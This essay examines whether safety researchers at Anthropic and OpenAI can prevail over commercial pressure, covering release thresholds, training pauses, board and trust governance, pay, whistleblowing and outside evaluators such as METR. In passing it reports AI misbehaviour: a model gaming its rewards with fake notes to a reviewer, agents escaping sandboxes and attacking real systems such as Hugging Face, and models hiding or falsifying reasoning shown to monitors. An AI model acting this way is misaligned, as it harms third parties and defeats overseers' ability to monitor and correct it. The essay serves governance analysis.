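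If a model crosses a developer's threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release. Still, he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model can always find a reason to make an exception.

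Anthropic could have narrowed the definition again in November, but instead it declared that it had met the threshold. Its stock market filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says the model itself had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses one model and the filing describes where the company expects its research to go.

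The announcement did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the February version of its policy, Anthropic responds to this threshold with ambitious security research, complete records of AI development, systematic alignment tests and outside review of the risk reports. Its 2025 policy also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and still included the promise to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. We can't tell whether the old policy would have forced a pause in November, because it defined the threshold differently and Anthropic might have had the safeguards in place. But the company gave up the promise less than nine months before it announced an acceleration of the kind the promise was meant to cover.

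The statement is also only partly an admission against interest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An investor who accepted that plan could take the statement as a sign that it was working.

### When companies accepted a cost

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no plans for either but wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened a larger loss because it pressured military contractors to stop using Claude too.

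Anthropic knew about these threats before it refused, and OpenAI took over some of the work within hours, so this is the clearest costly signal among the public cases. The refusal attracted some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. But Anthropic could hardly have expected this to outweigh the government's hostility.

The dispute peaked in the same week that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The two decisions suggest that its leaders will give up a customer on principle but won't commit to stop developing models. Anthropic lost revenue by refusing the department, but its research didn't slow. With a pause, it could have lost its place at the frontier, which its leaders consider necessary for the company's mission.

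In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said was too powerful to release widely in a secure way (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company gave up sales by restricting the model but gained a great deal of attention, and Bloomberg notes that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". Anthropic later sold a model with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to ordinary customers and gave selected partners access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. The restriction therefore delayed some of the revenue from its most capable models, but Anthropic did not lose all of it.

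Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed a model, known only as Model 2, that the company planned to use only internally. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have held it back because it was specialised or dangerous, or because releasing it would help rivals move faster. A company gains an advantage by keeping its best research model to itself, so we shouldn't count the decision as a sacrifice for safety unless we know the reason for it.

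Some of Anthropic's less publicised decisions may be better evidence of its priorities. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff noticed that the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned those to training only after fixing them. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

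Anthropic made these decisions before any public scandal about escaped models and got no credit for them at the time, which makes them more persuasive than a pause announced after an incident. However, the only account is Anthropic's own, published on August 31, when the company was under pressure to show that it had been careful. The changes also served its commercial interests, because customers don't want a model that cheats, and a thief who copied Mythos could have destroyed much of its value. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked tests run by outside contractors, and its models broke into real systems during those tests.

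After those break-ins, Anthropic stopped more of its work. It halted all cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it began reviewing its records, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that it covered some aspects of training, and OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also put a large training run on hold without giving a start date. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with alignment and safety work. OpenAI says the changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure, and its total computing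 use seems to have barely fallen.

The new protections failed within five weeks. On September 20, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access used the service that looks up website addresses to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a report within a week and paused training again (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for self-improving AI, said the company had stopped running its most capable models internally until it had strengthened its systems.

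The second pause is probably a stronger signal than the first. Sending questions to a chatbot did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, so a company that cared only about appearances might have fixed the gap and kept training. But OpenAI had already acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and had strong reason to avoid another. The research group Transluce had also reported signs that an OpenAI agent tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about this, so the public may not know all the reasons for the pause.

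Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that develops AI standards, called the two companies' summer pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". When a company chooses the length of its own pause after an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it stopped for as long as the safety team wanted or only for as long as it could without hurting its business.

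### What employees told Axios

In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some also said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could solve these problems or whether the companies should stop training new models. Those with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety.

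OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the hardest work was still ahead and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It pointed to the delay in pretraining that Amodei described publicly six days later. Neither company, in the replies Mills quotes, disputed that many employees are worried.

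Two dozen is a large number of sources for a story like this, and they are unlikely to have all invented the same concern. But the two companies employ thousands of people, so their accounts don't show what proportion of employees agree. People who are alarmed are also more likely to talk to a journalist than people who think the work is going well. Readers don't know how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had used the models themselves, or whether any had a personal grievance. Some people who described the debates were outside the companies.

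The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since employees could lose their jobs for discussing unreleased models, but anonymity prevents readers from checking whether a source was in a position to know. The most credible parts of the story are those that named people have supported elsewhere. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had already said publicly that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and both companies had reported agents escaping from tests. The fear that executives will choose profit is a prediction about future releases. If Anthropic or OpenAI releases one of these models, outsiders will need to know what the company's safety team recommended to judge whether the prediction came true.

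### Which conflicts become public

The companies seem readier to give up a few weeks than to accept an obligation that could stop them indefinitely. OpenAI paused for two weeks. Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for a month and later postponed its next model by at least six weeks. But OpenAI failed to deliver the large amount of computing power it had committed to Superalignment, and Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise to pause. OpenAI's decision to put its largest run on hold without a date for resuming it is a partial exception. Most of the pauses also followed an incident that had shown the danger, which is much easier to act on than a safety team's warning about something that hasn't happened.

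This pattern mostly fits the view that safety work continues only where it is convenient. The Defense Department dispute counts against that view, and so does the April freeze, because Anthropic began it before the public knew of a problem. We don't know what would have happened if a safety team had asked for a year's delay.

The public cases are also a poor sample of all the conflicts inside these companies. People who lose an argument may resign and explain why, as Leike did, while those who win usually stay and say nothing, because they have no complaint and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company can publicise its sacrifices for safety and keep quiet about when it overruled its researchers. Some conflicts never happen because a researcher expects to lose and doesn't ask for more time, or a manager expects an objection and changes the plan first.

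The disputes that become public can give a misleading picture of how often safety staff win. Suppose they have 100 disputes with product teams and win 60. If outsiders hear about one in four losses but only one in 20 wins, they will know of ten losses and three wins, and conclude that safety staff usually lose. If the company announces one in four wins and only one in 20 losses leaks out, outsiders will know of 15 wins and two losses, and overestimate how often safety staff win. Both kinds of selection occur at Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody outside the companies knows which is stronger.

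The sample is small, and nearly all the cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, where many former employees speak publicly and journalists have good sources. A company would not appear here if it had no safety team to overrule, or if its staff never talked to reporters.

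## Can a company's own governance protect its safety researchers?

A safety researcher who finds something alarming usually tells a manager, who tells an executive, who tells the chief executive. Any of them can decide the problem isn't serious enough to delay a launch. Companies have tried to guard against this by giving committees the power to stop a release, by letting people with no financial stake choose directors, and by promising not to punish staff who speak up.

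### Who can stop a release

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) coverage of the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They can only advise. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can overrule him. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

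Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. Kolter was under oath and knew the facts, so his testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power to delay releases. We can't tell from it whether the committee would use that power against a launch that mattered greatly to the company.

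A committee also has to learn of a problem in time to act. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired staff to help them oversee the company. A power to block releases is also of limited use against damage a model does during testing.

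Sometimes a release goes ahead without the required review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony by Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, that people in India could use a version of GPT-4 before the company's internal Deployment Safety Board had assessed it. Campbell didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to get used to following its process before the stakes rose.

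*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that Anthropic's board usually hears of release decisions only afterwards. It also reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. On paper, therefore, OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power to stop a launch than any body at Anthropic.

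### Internal audit

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into "three lines of defence". The people who build and sell the product are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks they create. Specialists in risk and compliance are the second line, and they set limits and challenge the first line's decisions. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check whether the other two are doing their jobs. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) suggests how AI companies could adopt this model, partly to find risks that nobody has taken responsibility for.

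A safety team doesn't fit neatly into the three lines model. It builds safeguards, which is first-line work, and then helps judge whether the AI model is safe with those safeguards in place, which is second-line work. It is therefore partly assessing its own work, even if executives don't interfere.

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could tell directors how much risk the company is actually taking and give whistleblowers someone to contact. Much of an auditor's job is to check that the company follows its own policy, which doesn't require being better than the safety team at judging whether a model is deceptive. Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed to cover its contractors for eleven months. An auditor might have found the gap much sooner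 by asking for a list of everyone using the models and checking whether the filters applied to each group.

The accounting fraud at the American telecoms company WorldCom shows why the reporting line matters. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, began investigating suspicious entries in the accounts. The finance chief, who was behind the fraud and supervised her department, asked her to postpone the investigation. Cooper went to the board's audit committee instead, and her team exposed $3.8 billion of false accounting. If she could have reported only to the finance chief, he might have stopped her.

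Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' skill. Skilled auditors are especially hard to find in AI because most people who understand a frontier model well enough to audit it already work for a developer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers whether to use employees or outside contractors, since outsiders may be more independent but create another way for company secrets to leak. It also considers how often to audit, because an annual audit could miss several models.

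A stock market listing doesn't guarantee any of this. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose, does not. Even at companies that have them, internal auditors may spend most of their time on financial controls and never look at how the company tests its models.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. This status lets directors legally put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public purpose, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit easier to bring, and some of its employees probably own enough to qualify. Anyone who sued would probably lose,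 because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

OpenAI accepted a stricter duty as a condition of its 2025 restructuring. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the commercial company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This rule comes close to removing the conflict of interest. However, OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues, and a director can sincerely believe that the mission requires the company to launch first.

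### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also wanted people outside the company to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. The number of directors they could elect rose in stages to four out of seven. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

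The trustees don't vote on launches themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop company decisions but would mostly have to act through the directors it appoints. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the Trust had to receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice would give the trustees time to object.

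Trust-appointed directors did not hold a majority on the board for most of 2026. Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that they became a majority in April. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three Trust appointees on a board of six. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could usually break a tie. The seat was still empty in late October. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling it, so the delay suggests they saw no urgent need to outvote the company's leaders.

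Anthropic's stock market listing in November kept the Trust's four seats but changed who controls the rest:

| Seats | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The Trust | The Trust, but staff may vote on one of them |
| Two | Common shareholders | The seven co-founders |
| One | Preferred shareholders | The seven co-founders |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If most of them can't agree, the share follows the public shareholders' vote. It disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust could become the dominant power once the founders leave.

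Until then, the founders and employees together may be able to defeat it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, says that one of the Trust's four directors is specially designated. If the Trust nominates this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The founders already choose three directors, so a fourth who sided with them would give them a majority. This is probably what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders, with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

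The listing therefore protected Anthropic from outside investors much better than it protected the Trust from Anthropic's founders. This is good for safety if the founders remain more careful than investors would be, but it gives a safety researcher little help in a disagreement with the founders.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, according to a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that Gioino (2026) describes in *Harvard Law*. Fried thinks this "kill switch" makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who fear dismissal won't go too far. But a trustee who backs down when investors object can't do much to protect a safety researcher whose findings would cost those investors money.

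Outsiders have struggled to check the terms. One of them, loops, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the Trust, and assumed the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. An earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, suggested that the agreement might leave the Trust with no real power. The 2026 appointments suggest this was too pessimistic, but the Trust has never publicly opposed Anthropic's leaders over a launch.

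Much depends on who the trustees are, and Frazier calls choosing them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October they were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They would probably notice if executives were hiding something from the board, but it's less clear that they could tell whether a safety team's objection to a model was technically sound.

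### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, a much broader power than the Trust's. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, stay off the commercial board. OpenAI met this condition in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was once a trustee of Anthropic's Trust. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

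The foundation also owns about a quarter of the business, a stake worth nearly $200 billion, so its planned charitable giving depends on the company's success. Anthropic designed its Trust to avoid this sort of financial interest. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's two formal delays are now some evidence that it can. Fried remains sceptical because Altman chose the current board, and suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it hinders a stock market listing.

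Researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta have no comparable protection. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to one. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

### Why OpenAI's board could not dismiss Altman for long

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control of the company. Its six directors included Altman and Greg Brockman. The other four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On November 17 those four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned that day.

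The directors had enough votes, but they had not secured anyone else's support. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Neither staff nor investors got a detailed explanation. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, sided with the staff who wanted him back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

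Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, so employees could leave and still work together. Nearly all of the roughly 770 staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with few employees and an angry main investor. Late on November 21 they agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

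People still disagree about why the employees revolted. One explanation is money: staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Another is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They made a serious accusation against Altman without giving examples, and they had no permanent successor ready. Employees may also have thought that Altman was a good leader and the board was wrong.

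Some staff may have wanted Altman back for the sake of the mission. Campbell, who later criticised OpenAI's handling of safety, testified that she had understood that his return was the best way to stop the company from falling apart. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued under a company with no nonprofit overseeing it.

If the board failed mainly because it was poorly prepared, a future board that published its evidence and lined up a successor might succeed. But if the main reason was that employees had money at stake, a dismissal would be even harder today, because they have far more to lose. The staff's letter doesn't show which explanation is right, since someone protecting their shares and someone who thought the board had behaved unfairly would both have signed it.

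It's also unclear how much the dispute was about safety. An independent review commissioned by the new board found that a breakdown in trust caused Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It said the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that no review was needed. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor testifying for Musk, said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct if it had happened. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the jury did not decide whether the directors were right to dismiss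 Altman.

Fried draws a bleak lesson from the outcome. The directors thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe OpenAI, but after they tried to remove him, he stayed in charge and most of them left the board. Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors refused in 2021 to renew the licence of its Israeli business, but the parent company, Unilever, gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the product there. In both cases, directors used a legal power to protect the mission and ended up further from their goal.

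Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, the third being Anthropic, and three cases are too few to show that such boards usually fail. But the 2023 crisis shows that a frontier developer's staff can decide a dispute over control even when they have no formal vote. Anthropic's employees now have a vote on one of the Trust's directors. Whether that helps safety depends on what they want, and pay is likely to be one influence on them.

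### Shares and pay

A researcher who owns $5 million of their employer's shares loses $150,000 if a safety finding delays a launch and the share price falls by 3%. Few researchers would suppress a finding to avoid that loss, but the risk of it could affect how hard they look for another.

The sums are much larger for the people who make the final decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who judge the company's risk reports, are both Anthropic co-founders. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. That is about 1.4% of the company, which would be worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stake. If they do, a 1% fall in the share price would still cost each of them about $43 million, instead of $213 million.

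One remedy is to pay safety researchers a fixed cash salary instead of shares. After the 2008 financial crisis, the international body of regulators now called the Financial Stability Board similarly advised banks to pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses they oversee. But an early Anthropic employee who took only cash would have missed most of the company's enormous rise in value. Unless the salary were very high, many good researchers would refuse the job or move to a product team. Safety work might also lose standing if colleagues saw it as badly paid.

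A company could delay part of its safety researchers' pay. British regulators made large banks hold back at least 40% of the bonuses of staff who take major risks, usually for three years or more, so that losses had time to appear. A researcher whose shares paid out after ten years would gain little from rushing a launch and could lose a lot if the model later caused a scandal. Delayed pay wouldn't help with harm that never affects the share price. It could also make protest harder if researchers lost the shares by resigning, so a company that wanted to encourage dissent would have to let them keep what they had earned.

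None of this is certain to change researchers' judgements. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, advisers on a fixed fee still favoured the side they worked for. But changing how a company pays its safety team would be relatively cheap to try, and researchers could compare teams paid in different ways.

### Speaking up

A researcher who has lost an argument inside the company may want to warn people outside it. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made this very expensive. In May that year, Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, knowing he might lose his shares.

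Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' shares. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, because a busy executive may sign something without reading every clause. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and within days it began releasing former employees from the promise. Nobody knows how much criticism the agreements had already prevented.

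Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism, but said the company had never tied this restriction to shares staff had already earned. Anthropic promised not to enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. It later committed in its scaling policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising these concerns publicly.

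In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

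OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was still the only leading developer to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Some laws now also protect employees who raise concerns. Company policies mostly cover reports made inside the company or to the authorities, so they do less to meet the letter's last request.

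Outsiders can't easily judge how well these channels work, because a good one would often solve a problem before it became public. The few public cases are disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning after he sent the board a memo about weak security, and dismissed him in 2024. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. More recently, Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic have publicly said alarming things about the industry and kept their jobs. But the employees who told Axios in November that some models were too dangerous to release would not give their names. They were discussing confidential models, while Hubinger was giving a general opinion, and employees may think that this difference determines what they can safely say in public.

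### Can insiders achieve more than outsiders?

Researchers who stay at a company they disagree with often say they have more influence there than they would outside. They can see unreleased models, change a test before it runs, and talk to an executive before a decision is final. An outside critic usually learns of a danger after the company has dealt with it or failed to. On this view, people who resign make it easier for the company to ignore the problem, because their replacements will probably care less.

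There is some evidence that internal checks can work. Kolter's committee at OpenAI delayed releases without any public campaign, and Anthropic's staff got the company to freeze changes to its training environments in April 2026. But the committee's power came partly from two state attorneys general, who made OpenAI accept it in writing. OpenAI also changed its exit agreements within days of an outside report, although its own staff had presumably known about them for years. The reporters couldn't have written that story without help from insiders, so the change required people both inside and outside the company.

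The claim is also convenient for people who want to keep a well-paid, interesting job, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a company's safety claims. Superalignment's leaders had senior positions and a public promise of computing power, but they still didn't get what they asked for. An insider may also keep conceding small matters to save influence for a large one that never arises.

A company could provide much better evidence of its safety team's influence by recording each recommendation the team makes before a launch, along with the cost of following it, and publishing the record a year or two later with dangerous details removed. If leaders often accepted advice that cost them weeks of sales, safety researchers would have a strong case for staying. If leaders accepted only advice that cost little, staff would learn that they had less influence than they thought. New researchers could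 start without the company's help by listing the decisions that would make them leave and giving the list to someone they trust.

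## Can outside evaluators be independent of the companies they assess?

An employee who talks publicly about a dangerous model may lose their job. Outside evaluators don't face that risk, but they usually can't see an unreleased model unless the company lets them. Their independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, what they are allowed to see, who controls publication and who can end the arrangement.

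An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' abilities. METR wrote three of them without the developer's involvement, all about Chinese models that anyone could download. No company could edit or block those three reports, but METR also had no inside view of how the developers trained or used the models.

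Inside access matters more now that many dangers arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can learn much more than someone testing from outside, but they also rely on the company for equipment, desks and answers to their questions.

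A company can control what evaluators publish in two main ways. It can hold a publication veto, which lets it block a report entirely, or a redaction right, which only lets it remove passages, so readers at least know that the report exists.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR published assessments of Anthropic under three different sets of terms in the autumn of 2026:

| | September | October | November |
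|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claude Mythos 5.1 | The misalignment section of the August risk report | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | Ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Unpublished data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's power over the text | Could edit it | Could redact it or veto publication | Could redact non-public information |

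METR (2026) drafted the September text as a summary for the model's system card. Anthropic could edit the draft, but METR had to approve the final wording, so Anthropic couldn't attribute to METR a view it didn't hold. Readers still can't tell what METR first wrote or what it gave up to reach an agreement.

In October Anthropic had a veto but did not use it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions. This is good evidence about one review, but a veto makes it hard to judge a series of them. If an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them harsh, and the company blocked three of the harsh ones, the public would see seven reviews, only one of them harsh. All seven could truthfully state that the company had redacted nothing.

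Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

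The November assessment shows how the redaction terms work in practice, though METR did most of the research before Anthropic announced the new access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff between mid-August and late October. Brinsa writes that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions and got more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

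Anthropic did not apply the better terms to everything METR published. On November 9, four days after the assessment came out, METR (2026) released a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic again had the chance to edit the text. METR had made those observations in September, before the new arrangement. Readers can't judge from METR's name alone how free it was to write what it thought, so they need to check the terms of each report.

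METR's spring pilot with four companies used a different rule, under which METR gave each company a private report and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. This means that anything a company ignores stays secret. Requiring companies to request redactions is better for readers because anything a company ignores is published, which matters especially when a company is busy or would prefer not to explain its refusal.

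Anthropic chose to work with METR in all these cases, and METR took no payment. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture could survive without Anthropic, but it partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

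### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

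METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A trustworthy summary would have been nearly as good as the original if the evidence had been clear, but another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. Brinsa reports that METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. Both reasons are plausible, and anyone who fears a race between AI developers should want to keep some of this information from Anthropic's competitors. But redactions that slow rivals also protect Anthropic's lead, so we can't tell how much each reason mattered.

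To its credit, Anthropic did not use its redaction right to hide METR's main conclusions, including the finding that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold months earlier. That finding was partly welcome, though, because Amodei had given faster AI research as his first reason for slowing down.

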